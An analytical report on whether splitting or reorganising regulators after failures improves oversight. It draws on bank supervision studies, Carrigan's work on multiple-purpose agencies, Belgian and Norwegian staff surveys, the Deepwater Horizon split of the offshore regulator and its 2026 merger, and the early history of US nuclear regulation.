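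Federal and state supervisors took turns examining the same banks under the same rules, but from 1996 to 2010 federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often. The gap was widest in ratings of management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits during federal supervisors' turns. Some put their accounts in order before a federal examination, so the real gap in standards may be larger than the gap in ratings.

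State supervisors also raised ratings more often, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that they were partly undoing the federal downgrades. Some of this would happen even if neither supervisor were trying to counteract the other. If a bank deserves a 1 by the state's standards and a 2 by federal standards, its rating will go back and forth between 1 and 2, with all the downgrades coming from the federal supervisor and all the upgrades from the state.

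Leniency seems to have been harmful. States whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and their failed banks' assets sold at a bigger discount. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from ratings, because the examination schedule doesn't determine which states are lenient. State supervisors were more lenient mainly where local unemployment was high, but also where they lacked money and skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners are lenient with banks because they hope to work there, which was one of Barkow's explanations for capture.

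Two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks when the state supervisors' association wrote to them about an early version of the paper (CSBS 2012). The Federal Reserve is one of the federal supervisors in the comparison, so they weren't entirely disinterested. But they didn't control the examination calendar, so it is hard to dismiss the difference in ratings as bias.

The rotation itself changed how supervisors divided their work. Before it, banks had faced both federal and state supervision in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient once the two took turns, although no agency had been renamed or had lost its independence.

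### When the OTS was the new regulator

The OTS had itself replaced a discredited supervisor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board. Congress created it in 1989 after a wave of thrift failures in the 1980s that critics blamed partly on lenient supervision. According to Granja and Leuz, the OTS was at first known for being strict and cracked down on insolvent thrifts that the board had left alone. By 2007 the OTS was promising in its five-year plan to listen to, learn from and collaborate with the thrifts and the public.

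The OTS was also strict at first, and a study that ended four years after 1989 might have found it successful too. Most of the evidence on the 2011 transfer also covers only about four years, which is too short to conclude that transfers succeed where new regulators fail. Thrifts had stopped setting aside extra money for losses by early 2013, probably because they had caught up, but the gap in non-performing loans lasted until at least the end of 2015.

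The reason the OTS became lenient can only be inferred from its history. It supervised only thrifts, whose number fell from 1,628 in 1994 to 815 in 2007. Between 1998 and 2010, 120 thrifts became commercial banks, while only 43 banks became thrifts. An agency that is losing the institutions it supervises has a reason to keep the rest happy. The OCC supervised many other banks, so losing a few thrifts would matter less to it. Its examiners could also compare thrifts with those banks, which would make poor practice easier to spot.

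Closing the OTS also removed the option Countrywide had used in 2006. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from giving banks one fewer supervisor to choose from, which wouldn't apply in an industry with only one regulator. Other explanations are possible, because changes in the law had removed many advantages of being a thrift, and a new regulator might have drifted less if its industry had been growing. One agency's history isn't enough to separate these causes.

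### Where the evidence stops

Besides closing the OTS, the Dodd-Frank Act created a consumer regulator with powers over banks that had more than $10 billion in assets, required those banks to run stress tests and made it easier for banks to open branches in other states. Granja and Leuz accounted for both the $10 billion threshold and the branching rules, and the estimated increase in lending stayed at about 9%. Those checks concern lending, so they don't directly rule out that the other provisions affected enforcement. The change came suddenly at the handover, a year after the Act passed, so the new supervisors are the most likely cause.

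Nobody knows whether the transfer made a banking disaster less likely. Granja and Leuz tracked late payments and write-offs on business loans through 2019. Both rose sharply after the transfer, then fell to about the level at commercial banks, so thrifts don't seem to have expanded by making reckless loans. But there was no crisis like that of 2008 in those years. By mid-2015, about 18% of the thrifts and 16% of the commercial banks had failed, merged or closed, but a merger is weak evidence about a bank's safety. Granja and Leuz also leave open whether having fewer supervisors will be good for the financial system in the long run.

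To repeat this in an industry such as offshore drilling, a government would need a stricter regulator that already knew how to inspect similar sites. Banking had such a regulator because American banks have several supervisors doing much the same job.

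## Comparisons across agencies and surveys of their staff

Most industries have only one regulator, so researchers usually can't study companies that switch regulators. Instead, they have compared agencies that do different mixes of work, or surveyed public servants about their workplace after repeated reorganisations. American agencies that combine regulation with other jobs get lower performance ratings, but splitting them wouldn't necessarily raise the ratings. Surveys in Belgium and Norway suggest that frequent reorganisation makes public bodies more cautious and their staff more reluctant to speak up.

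### The ratings and the gap

From 2002 to 2008 the White House budget office graded nearly every federal programme, using a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. The office's examiners worked with each agency's staff and gave marks for a programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the marks for results, which measured how far a programme had met its goals. He combined the marks for 1,062 programmes into a score out of 100 for each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to programmes with more money.

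He counted an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one non-regulatory one, such as research or grants.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Doesn't regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Multiple-purpose regulator | 38 | 47.9 |

Multiple-purpose regulators scored 24% lower than other regulators. The Cato Institute review mistakenly reports this difference as 32%, which is how much higher the other regulators scored.

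Only 11 of the agencies do nothing but regulate, so a few unusual ones could move that average a lot. Carrigan therefore compared the 38 multiple-purpose regulators with all 106 other agencies. The gap was 9 points, or 9.5 once he allowed for each agency's funding and political leaning. It was also 9.5 when he compared agencies within the same government department, which removes differences between departments. The true gap could plausibly be from about 2 to 17 points.

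The two groups' scores overlap a lot, which the averages don't show. The best multiple-purpose regulator scored 86.8, while the weakest agency that only regulates scored 40. An agency's mix of jobs, its funding and politics together accounted for only 11% of the variation in scores.

### What a high rating means

A programme scored well if it met its goals, whether or not it made an industry safer. For example, a regulator whose goal was to inspect 500 sites a year would meet it by inspecting 500, even if its inspectors missed most of the faults. The Cato Institute reviewer similarly objected that a heavy-handed regulator could get a good rating for efficiently destroying an industry. He also pointed out that the executive branch was rating its own programmes.

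Carrigan replied to such concerns that careless marking would make a real gap harder to detect, but wouldn't create one. To produce a false gap, examiners would have had to be harsher on multiple-purpose regulators in particular. He thought this unlikely because examiners graded programmes one at a time, and an agency's regulatory programmes might not have had the same examiner as its other programmes.

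The agencies' politics are a more serious problem. The ratings began under President George W. Bush, and more conservative agencies did better. An agency about as conservative as the Department of the Interior scored 11 points higher than one about as liberal as the Department of Labor, more than the gap Carrigan was trying to explain. He adjusted for this using a survey in which academics, journalists and think-tank staff judged how liberal or conservative agencies were. But the survey mostly covered whole departments, so it couldn't distinguish the mine safety agency from the rest of the Department of Labor. His comparison within departments is somewhat reassuring, because agencies in the same department often have similar politics.

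### Neglect, confusion or conflict

Multiple-purpose regulators seem to do both their regulatory work and their other work poorly. After the Gulf oil spill and the Fukushima meltdown, critics argued that the regulators had neglected safety in favour of their other jobs, and Biber's theory predicts such neglect because safety work is hard to measure. If it were common, regulatory programmes should score worse than the other programmes in the same agency, but in Carrigan's data they averaged 49.0 and the others 48.2. Agencies that spent a larger share of their money on regulation did no better or worse than those that spent less.

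This counts against the theory of neglect but doesn't refute it, because agencies helped to set their own goals. An agency that cared little about safety could have proposed easy safety goals and then met them, although the budget office had to approve any changes.

Another possibility is that staff with several missions don't know which one matters. To test this, Carrigan used surveys of federal employees from 2006 and 2008, each with more than 200,000 replies. He calculated the share of each agency's staff who strongly agreed with the statement "I know how my work relates to the agency's goals and priorities". The share was about 29% at multiple-purpose regulators and 32% elsewhere.

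Agencies with clearer goals got better ratings, by about half a point for each extra percentage point of staff who strongly agreed. At that rate, a shortfall of 3 percentage points explains only about 1.5 points of the gap. In Carrigan's full calculation, allowing for clarity similarly reduced the gap from 9.5 points to 8.2, or by 14%. With two other measures of clarity, the reductions were 9% and 19%. When he compared agencies within departments, clarity explained none of the gap.

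The survey question may also miss conflicts between an agency's goals. An official who sells drilling leases and a colleague who works toward a contradictory goal can both know exactly how their work serves the agency's goals and still work against each other.

Carrigan (2018) found in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff in these agencies were also less sure how their work related to the agency's goals. The conflict between supporting and restraining the same people severely strained the US Social Security Administration when it had to start judging disability claims. Its staff had seen themselves as advocates for the people they paid, and now they had to turn some of them down.

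This suggests that the number of missions matters less than whether they conflict over the same target. Missions conflict in this way when an agency leases the seabed to oil companies and also inspects their rigs. An agency that inspects rigs and maps earthquakes probably doesn't have this problem, and splitting it would be harder to justify. The earlier ratings study fits this reading fairly well. Carrigan also examined agencies that combined one of six other kinds of programme with different work, and only those that provided services directly through federal staff had clearly lower scores.

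### Why Carrigan doubts that splitting is the remedy

In his thesis, Carrigan calculated that separating the jobs of an average multiple-purpose regulator would be associated with a 20% higher score. This predicts the effect of a split only if the separated agencies would come to resemble agencies that had never been combined. They might not, since they would start with the old agency's staff and industry.

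Congress may also give several jobs to one agency because the work is politically contested or hard to divide, and that kind of work might go badly under any structure. Carrigan couldn't follow agencies before and after they lost a mission, because the budget office regraded only some programmes each year. He considered whether poor performance might cause changes in structure. If politicians had been splitting up the worst multiple-purpose regulators, the ones left in the data would have looked better, so the real gap would be larger than 9.5 points. But this doesn't address the possibility that multiple-purpose regulators had harder jobs from the start.

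Carrigan doubts the remedy mainly because splitting an agency can lose coordination. *Clarity or collaboration* (Carrigan, 2018) uses a mathematical model to weigh this loss against the clearer priorities of separate agencies, and finds that either arrangement can do better. Uncertainty about what politicians want can even help when an agency's best guess is wrong. If politicians care more about safety but the agency is sure they want oil, it will neglect safety. If it has doubts, it may put some effort into both.

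The performance ratings are a poor measure of lost coordination. Examiners graded each programme against its own goals, so two separated agencies could both score well while failing to solve a problem that needed both of them. Carrigan also concluded from his history of the Minerals Management Service that politicians and the public had helped push it towards oil production, and separating its offices wouldn't have removed that pressure.

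Keeping the agency whole also has risks. In his article on competing mandates, Carrigan warned that an agency may neglect some of its goals if it deals with a conflict by favouring others, and may lose coordination if it separates its missions internally. He advised reformers to concentrate on agencies that must both support and restrain the same target.

The Cato Institute reviewer agreed that nobody can be sure a reorganised agency will do well. His example was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the financial crisis to concentrate on protecting consumers. He described complaints that it had overstepped its powers and run a hostile workplace, and noted that Congress cancelled one of its rules in 2017. Cato is a libertarian think tank that often criticises regulation. Most of these complaints have little to do with how many missions the bureau had, but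 the case suggests that a regulator with a clear mission can still lose support in Congress.

### What repeated reorganisation does to staff

Staff have to go through a split even if it is sensible on paper, and many will have been through others. In *More reforms, less innovation?*, Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen (2017) studied 45 public bodies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, which has its own government. They matched a database of formal reorganisations since 1980 with a 2013 survey in which the bodies' chief executives rated how typical innovation, risk-taking, experiment and creativity were of their organisation.

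To measure how much reorganisation each body had been through, the researchers gave every reform a strength and reduced its weight as it got older:

reform history = sum of (strength ÷ years since the reform)²

The researchers scored the strength of a change as 3 if the organisation gained or lost units or existing tasks, 2 if it got a new legal status or a task new to government, and 1 if it got a new name or moved to another ministry. Absorbing another organisation two years before the survey adds 2.25 to the total, while a name change two years before adds 0.25. Absorbing another organisation ten years before adds 0.09. The researchers then divided each total by the average across organisations.

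These weights are assumptions, so the study can't show that a new name matters less than a merger. But the results were similar when the researchers counted reforms without weighting them.

Chief executives of bodies that had been through more reform reported less innovative cultures. The difference was modest. A body one standard deviation above the average for reform history scored about 0.04 lower for innovation, on a scale from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.67. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce one this strong about 7% of the time. A few bodies had been through far more reorganisation than the rest, and they may account for much of the pattern.

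The result hardly changed when Wynen and colleagues lowered the scores of organisations that claimed an innovative culture but made little use of techniques such as customer surveys and quality standards. They did this because chief executives might exaggerate how innovative their organisations are.

The researchers suspect that repeated reorganisation feels like a threat, so managers take more decisions themselves and staff fall back on familiar routines for fear of being noticed for a mistake. The study didn't measure either reaction. Another possible explanation is that governments reorganise less innovative bodies more often, but the researchers think this is unlikely to be the main one because many of the reforms had nothing to do with performance. They also accept that a single reorganisation can be beneficial.

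It's unclear what this means for safety regulators. An inspector who sticks to routine may be more consistent but may also miss a new kind of danger. About half of the 45 bodies mainly regulated, made policy or exercised public authority, and the rest mainly provided services. The researchers didn't estimate the effect of reorganisation separately for the two groups.

The method also leaves out the kind of reorganisation that often follows a disaster. It counts only changes that a body survived, so a new body starts with a count of zero. When the US Interior Department split its offshore regulator in October 2011, it closed one body and created two. Both would have started at zero, although they inherited staff who had seen the tax collectors leave only a year earlier.

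### Silence and political signals

Norwegian evidence bears more directly on safety. Wynen, Kleizen, Verhoest and colleagues (2020), in *Just keep silent*, combined staff surveys with a database of reorganisations to study "defensive silence", in which employees keep ideas and opinions to themselves because they fear conflict. They found that repeated reorganisation affected how much staff kept silent. The University of Antwerp's GOVTRUST Centre of Excellence, where several of the researchers work, lists defensive silence among the harmful effects of repeated reform. In a safety regulator, an engineer who thinks a colleague has approved a dangerous design might keep quiet about it.

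The same group found that after repeated reorganisation, staff pay more attention to political signals, meaning hints about what ministers want. Just after a disaster, ministers usually want strictness, so attentive staff might inspect more thoroughly. A few years later, the same staff might notice that ministers have become more interested in growth. Repeatedly reorganising a regulator to make it more independent could therefore make its staff less independent of the government.

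The GOVTRUST Centre of Excellence also reports that repeatedly reorganised bodies have higher staff absence, and that their senior managers feel less free to set policy. The absence study followed organisations over time, which makes it easier to tell whether reorganisation came before the absence. Absence is also closer to behaviour than a survey opinion is. In Australia, the group found that managers gave less support to staff with new ideas after several reorganisations, and by 2023 it was studying bullying and harassment as consequences of workplace change.

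The results point in the same direction across three countries, but they come from one overlapping group of researchers, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be. The centre says that research on repeated reform is still limited and that little is known about why the harm occurs. The surveys also cover public bodies in general and mostly record what staff think of their workplace, which may not reflect how well a regulator inspects.

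## Audits of the US offshore oil regulator since 2010

The US offshore oil regulator is the best-documented example of a regulator that a government broke up after a disaster. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. Within eighteen months the Interior Department had split the Minerals Management Service (MMS) into three parts. Almost six years after the explosion, government auditors found that the new safety regulator was still using MMS manuals. It wrote most of the missing procedures in 2017 and 2018, after a critical audit and mostly under a new director. In 2026 the government merged the leasing and safety regulators again.

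### Why the government split the MMS

The MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and regulated the safety of their rigs. Interior ordered the agency's break-up on 19 May 2010, while the well was still leaking. In June it renamed the agency the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement as an interim step, and that autumn it moved revenue collection to a separate office. On 1 October 2011 Interior divided the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over drilling permits, inspections and safety rules.

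Officials reasoned that an agency responsible for producing oil and revenue would go easy on oil companies. BSEE's *Reforms*, the bureau's own account of the changes, says the split separated enforcement from raising revenue. There was some evidence that the two jobs conflicted. In September 2010, an official board reported that, according to some environmental staff, managers had changed or played down findings of possible environmental harm to speed up drilling. The board's findings appear in *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

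In his case study of the MMS, Carrigan gives more weight to politics than to structure. He argues that the revenue collectors already worked largely apart from the offshore staff, and that the political demand for oil would have affected a separate safety regulator too.

The board's evidence is inconclusive, but it does describe a real conflict within the offshore staff. The 2011 split left part of that conflict in place because BOEM kept both leasing and environmental reviews (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Staff who wanted to soften a review to speed up a lease still worked in the same bureau as the reviewers.

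### Reforms that came before the new bureau

BSEE has claimed credit for reforms that predate it. In *Reforms*, BSEE listed what it called the most significant changes resulting from its creation. They included two 2010 rules, one that set tougher standards for well design and cementing and one that required companies to run a safety management system. Interior issued both about a year before BSEE existed. Interior had also set up a new investigations unit in June 2010 and raised the maximum fine from $35,000 to $40,000 a day for each violation in August 2011, two months before the split that created BSEE.

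The number of inspectors in the Gulf rose 67%, from 55 in April 2010 to 92 in 2016, and the number of engineers rose from 106 in 2011 to 129 in 2016. Inspectors began to specialise in either wells or production. They also had to watch crews test the blowout preventer, the equipment that seals a well in an emergency, before drilling began. These changes in oversight practice needed money and new instructions more than a new bureau, since Congress could have paid for extra inspectors at the MMS.

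More inspectors can also make a regulator stricter whatever its structure. In *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2016), the economists Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen found that larger teams inspecting Gulf platforms imposed more severe sanctions. If BSEE used its extra staff to send bigger teams, penalties could have risen for that reason alone.

The number of inspections is a poor measure of the split's effect, because the law already required Interior to inspect every offshore facility at least once a year. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) reports that, according to officials, the MMS had struggled to do this with so few inspectors. BSEE could add unannounced visits, and made 541 in the Gulf in about the first eleven months of fiscal 2016. Without a matching figure for the MMS, that number doesn't show whether unannounced visits had become more common.

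### What the auditors found in 2016

BSEE itself thought its oversight was still weak, and in October 2013 it began an internal restructuring to create national programmes for investigations and enforcement. More than two years later, when GAO reported in February 2016, BSEE had still not finished the new policies.

BSEE investigates deaths, fires and spills offshore. In 2016 it still relied on an MMS policy from 2009, two MMS documents from 2010 and a chapter of the department's manual from 2003. Official inquiries in 2010 had criticised this guidance for lacking detailed requirements for planning investigations, gathering evidence and checking the quality of the work. The 2009 policy assigned a board to find trends in accidents, but officials said the board had never produced a report and had stopped work after the explosion. Nobody took over the job, and BSEE's managers thought it was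 enough to collect and file accident reports.

The investigations unit created in 2010 was a real addition, but its rules conflicted with the old procedures. The MMS handbook let the regional director choose the members of an investigation panel, while the unit's rules gave that choice to its chief. Officials disagreed about whether engineers or trained investigators should be in charge. All five panel investigations the unit had taken part in since August 2013 overran the eight-month target. Some BSEE officials thought the investigators' law enforcement backgrounds made companies less willing to talk openly about the causes of accidents.

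BSEE could warn a company, shut down equipment or a whole platform, impose fines, or ask BOEM to bar the company from operating offshore. It had no procedures with clear criteria for choosing among them, and its officials acknowledged that similar violations could lead to different penalties, even within the same regional office. Since 2012 it had required only two companies to submit a performance improvement plan, which can bring more frequent inspections.

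BSEE also had a legal duty to check every three years whether inflation justified a higher maximum fine. It let nearly five years pass and checked only after the auditors asked about it. The maximum stayed at $40,000 because inflation hadn't been high enough to round it up to $45,000, so the delay didn't affect it.

The finding most relevant to the split is that BSEE reversed a change in who supervised its environmental staff. In 2011, in response to the complaint that managers had put drilling first, BSEE created an environmental division whose field staff reported to its chief in Washington rather than to the regional directors, who ran offshore operations. In February 2015 BSEE's deputy director put them back under the regional directors. The GAO auditors found no analysis of the reasons, and the division's chief said he didn't know why it had happened. BSEE's leaders told the auditors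 that the change made the division consistent with other national programmes. Interior later argued that the 2011 arrangement had slowed other work, but gave the auditors no evidence.

The same division was new and had its own budget, but it fell far short of its targets because senior managers chose to leave posts empty. In fiscal 2014 the Gulf region aimed to check all the environmental paperwork that companies submitted, but checked less than a third. It aimed to verify compliance on site at 10% of facilities, but did so at less than 1%. Eight of its 22 funded posts were empty because the deputy director hadn't authorised hiring. By the end of fiscal 2015, BSEE had $7.1 million for environmental compliance that it hadn't spent.

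Inspectors may have changed how they worked after 2010 even though their manual was old. GAO measures agencies against federal standards that call for written policies, but experienced staff can do good work without them. BSEE officials said that many of their environmental methods were unwritten and known only to long-serving employees. The empty posts, missed targets and late investigations, however, were failures in the agency's work as well as its paperwork.

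Restructuring also became a reason to postpone other work, including work that could have shown whether BSEE was improving. BSEE put off checking the maximum fine because the restructuring had priority. In January 2015 it cancelled a contract for measures of its own performance because it wanted to finish reorganising first. That month, Interior's inspector general suspended an evaluation of BSEE's investigations to give the bureau time to complete the restructuring.

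### The failed attempt to find the riskiest platforms

Inspectors would do more good if they spent more time on dangerous platforms and less on safe ones. The MMS had been working on a way to do this since the 1990s. In 1998 it commissioned a model from Carnegie Mellon University, which it found too complex to use. In 2009 its Gulf office tested a method in two districts, and regional managers recommended adopting it immediately. The method saved time by having inspectors check only a sample of the equipment on low-risk platforms, but Interior's lawyers eventually decided that this wouldn't satisfy the legal duty to inspect every year.

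BSEE started again in 2012 with Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre. According to GAO, Argonne's model ranked platforms with a simple formula:

risk score = (sum of five indicators) × (number of components on the platform)

Two of the indicators measured size: whether the platform was a major complex and whether it had room for at least 15 wells. The other three were the number of inspections that found violations in the previous year, whether an accident occurred in that year, and whether one occurred in the previous two years.

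This formula can rate a platform with a clean record as riskier than one with a worse record. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that each indicator counts as one point. A large platform with 100 components and a clean record gets two points for its size, so it scores 200. A smaller platform with 50 components that failed an inspection and had a recent accident gets three points, so it scores 150.

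Regional staff objected that the model left out bankruptcies and changes of owner, when companies tend to spend less on maintenance. It also treated a violation that had led to a warning the same as one that had shut down a platform. BSEE's written plan was to use the score to find the riskiest 20% of platforms, then narrow the choice with other information, including inspectors' judgement. But a regional official told the auditors that BSEE's leaders relied heavily on the score alone when they chose platforms for a trial. Three of the leaders' top five choices were idle, so inspectors left them out.

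The first trial inspection went badly because headquarters hadn't told team members what their jobs were, and officials involved called it a failure. The second was better organised but took 500 to 600 hours of work, whereas a normal yearly inspection of a deep-water platform takes about 100 hours and tests more of the safety equipment. In July 2016 BSEE accepted a proposal from regional staff to bring back "blitz" inspections, which the MMS had used before the explosion. In a blitz, inspectors spend a few hours at each of about 50 facilities and check only one kind of high-risk equipment, such as cranes.

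The split may have contributed to this failure. Rusco, GAO's director for natural resources, told Congress in *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight* (2017) that poor communication had left headquarters and the regions distrusting each other. BSEE officials had told his team that the headquarters was new and had few existing relationships with regional staff. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, Rusco also told the hearing that headquarters especially mistrusted regional staff in the Gulf and relied heavily on consultants.

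The OTS employees who joined the OCC in 2011 entered an organisation that already had its own approach to examining banks. BSEE placed a new headquarters over the old regional offices, and the inherited staff knew the most about inspecting platforms. BSEE's leaders had some reason to be wary of those staff after 2010, but they lost several years by shutting them out and eventually returned to an MMS method.

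### From the High-Risk List to written procedures

GAO keeps a High-Risk List of federal programmes that are vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement, or that need broad reform. It added the management of federal oil and gas in 2011, partly because of the difficult reorganisation then under way. In February 2017 it expanded the entry to cover the restructuring of offshore oversight. Rusco told Congress that GAO based the expansion on the 2016 audit.

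The table shows when BSEE acted on the nine recommendations in that audit.

| What GAO asked for in 2016 | What BSEE did |
|---|---|
| Policies and procedures for investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement | Issued them in 2017 and 2018 |
| A way to find trends in accidents | Revised its investigations handbook by 2019 and issued a policy on classifying incidents in October 2021 |
| A plan for electronic case files | Issued a plan in September 2016 |
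| A clear explanation to companies of what investigators do | Presented one at an industry conference by March 2019 |
| Clear rules on who sits on investigation panels and when to report suspected crimes | Issued interim rules in March 2016 and a further policy in February 2018 |
| An analysis of the risks of the 2015 change for environmental staff | Supplied it in January 2020 |
| A review of old pollution-monitoring agreements with the Environmental Protection Agency | Approved a new agreement in July 2020 |
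| A plan for environmental staffing | Approved five new posts in 2020 |
| A system for reviewing the maximum fine on time | Issued a policy in April 2016 and a detailed procedure in February 2018 |

Two of these responses came within about two months of the audit, which suggests that nothing in the bureau's structure had prevented them. The new investigations procedures came seven or eight years after inquiries first criticised the old ones.

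Besides the audits, a new director contributed to the reforms. Scott Angelle took over in 2017 and ran a programme of more than 180 changes. 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle* quotes GAO's finding that he had designed some of them specifically to meet its recommendations. In March 2018, he had BSEE begin formal risk-based inspections that combined a numerical model with other information about a company's performance, much as regional staff had wanted. An energetic director might have done some of this without an audit, but the auditors had given Angelle a list of what to fix.

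GAO removed offshore restructuring from the High-Risk List in 2021, although federal oil and gas management overall stayed on it. The removal meant that BSEE had met GAO's criteria for this entry, such as committed leadership and demonstrated progress, but not that its inspections were free of problems. That April, GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2021) reported that BSEE had no robust process for checking about 8,600 miles of active pipelines on the floor of the Gulf. BSEE generally neither inspected them underwater nor required companies to do so.

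### Penalties that BSEE rarely uses

Oil companies must plug wells and remove platforms by a deadline after they finish using them. In 2024, GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* found that more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue as of June 2023, over 75% of those that were idle or on leases that had ended. Old platforms corrode and can collapse or leak, and taxpayers may have to pay for plugging and removal if the company goes bankrupt.

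BSEE mostly responded with citations and orders, which were in effect only warnings. It rarely issued fines, which could take years, and rarely tried to disqualify a company, partly because it was unclear what should trigger disqualification. The same complaint about disqualification was in the 2016 audit. GAO had closed the recommendation on enforcement procedures after BSEE issued new documents in 2017 and 2018, but in this part of its work at least, BSEE still rarely used its strongest penalties.

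Another cause was that BSEE was unsure whether it could enforce some of the deadlines, which better procedures wouldn't have fixed. The split may also have made disqualification harder, because BSEE could only recommend it and BOEM had to decide. BOEM held only about $3.5 billion in bonds from companies to cover a possible clean-up bill of $40 billion to $70 billion, and it had been working on proposals to deal with this shortfall for over a decade.

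### Separating the effects of the split from those of the audits

Few of the lasting improvements depended on the split. The main safety rules and the higher maximum fine preceded it, and extra funding paid for the additional inspectors. The separate reporting line for environmental staff most closely matched the split's official purpose, but it lasted less than four years. The regulator adopted the procedures on investigations and enforcement only after the 2016 audit, although inquiries had called for changes in both areas in 2010.

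The split may still have helped in ways that audits don't measure. A separate director of safety could argue for a larger budget, or refuse a request that the head of a combined agency would have granted. Auditors also look for problems, so they are more likely to report what BSEE failed to do than what it prevented. No similar offshore regulator stayed whole after a similar disaster, so there is none to compare BSEE with.

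Policy changed direction under both parties while the structure stayed the same, which fits Carrigan's emphasis on politics. The Obama administration introduced special safety rules for Arctic drilling, and the Trump administration has since tried twice to ease them. But political demand for production doesn't explain everything, because BSEE wrote its missing procedures mainly during Trump's first term, when the government strongly favoured drilling. A government that wants more oil can still improve how a safety agency is run, particularly when auditors keep checking.

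### The merger of 2026

On 3 April 2026 Interior announced that it would combine BOEM and BSEE in a new Marine Minerals Administration, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating it on 10 July. The merger doesn't fully recreate the MMS, because revenue collection stays separate (Mondaq, *Coming Full Circle*). It also reverses Interior's 2023 decision to move safety oversight of offshore wind from BOEM to BSEE, which was meant to make the division of responsibilities clearer (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*).

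Interior argues that one agency will coordinate leasing, permits and inspections better and avoid duplicated work. It promised that existing requirements would stay in force and that there would be "no regulatory rollbacks". According to Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*, the head of the National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, argued that two overlapping agencies applying the same law can cause delays and inconsistent decisions. The history of disqualification gives this argument some support, because one agency could now both find the violations and bar the company. But GAO did not recommend merging the bureaus in 2016, 2017 or 2024. It asked for clearer criteria, better leadership and more consultation, all of which were possible while the bureaus were separate.

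Senior Democrats in Congress asked GAO on 8 July to investigate the merger because they feared that Interior was "collapsing the firewall" between developing resources and overseeing safety (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). People who had investigated offshore regulation around the time of the spill also warned that the merger could harm oversight.

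Biber's argument lends some support to their worry, since leasing is much easier to measure than safety. Congress has ordered 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet over the coming decades, and the managers who must hold them may now be responsible for inspections too.

On 4 August, less than four weeks after Burgum signed the order, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026) reported a proposal to relax safety requirements for Arctic drilling. The proposal seems to conflict with the promise of no rollbacks, though Interior could reply that it promised only that the merger itself wouldn't change any rules. The merger probably didn't cause the proposal, since the first Trump administration tried something similar while the bureaus were separate. In March, before Interior announced the merger, BOEM had also proposed an estimated $6.2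 billion cut in the bonds that companies must post, according to Mondaq's *Move To Cut Red Tape For Offshore Oil And Gas Industry*. In 2024, GAO had advised BOEM to require more bonding.

The new agency soon lost its first leader. Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* that Matt Giacona, the acting director, would leave in early September for Halliburton, an oilfield services company. Barkow expects capture partly because of moves like this, but one departure doesn't show that Giacona favoured the industry, and officials could take industry jobs just as easily when there were two bureaus.

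## Two nuclear regulators rebuilt: the United States and Japan

The United States and Japan both decided that the officials who promote nuclear power shouldn't also police its safety. The United States separated the two jobs in 1975, but this seems to have changed little until the Three Mile Island accident four years later. Japan's first new regulator, created in 2001, stayed inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry later judged that the industry had captured it. Its second, created in 2012 after the Fukushima disaster, has been much stricter, keeping reactors shut for years and in 2024 refusing to let one restart. All three regulators inherited staff, so that alone can't explain why the last one behaved differently.

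### The American split of 1975

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and in 1954 told it both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the NRC's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements strict enough to hold back the industry. By the 1960s a growing number of critics thought its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had made a mockery of the new law on environmental statements, because its licensing boards could ignore environmental harm unless somebody raised it.

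According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), even supporters of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC took over regulation and began work on 19 January 1975. A research and development agency took over the rest and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

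The AEC lost its regulators because people had stopped trusting it, not because of a disaster. The split came in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident. The years between give a rough idea of what a split does without a disaster behind it, although nobody knows how the AEC would have behaved in those years if Congress had left it whole. In offshore drilling, the split, the new rules and the extra money all arrived within eighteen months of the spill, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

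The split also separated less than it appeared to, because the AEC's regulatory staff had worked under their own director, apart from the people who developed reactors, since 1961. These regulators moved to the NRC and took their work and rulebook with them. If regulation and reactor development competed mainly for the attention of the AEC's five commissioners, the split could have removed that conflict without changing much for the staff.

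### What investigators found after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped supplying the water that carried heat away from one of the reactors. Workers had left the valves on the backup supply closed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, turned down the emergency cooling, and the reactor partially melted. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls it the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant, although the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

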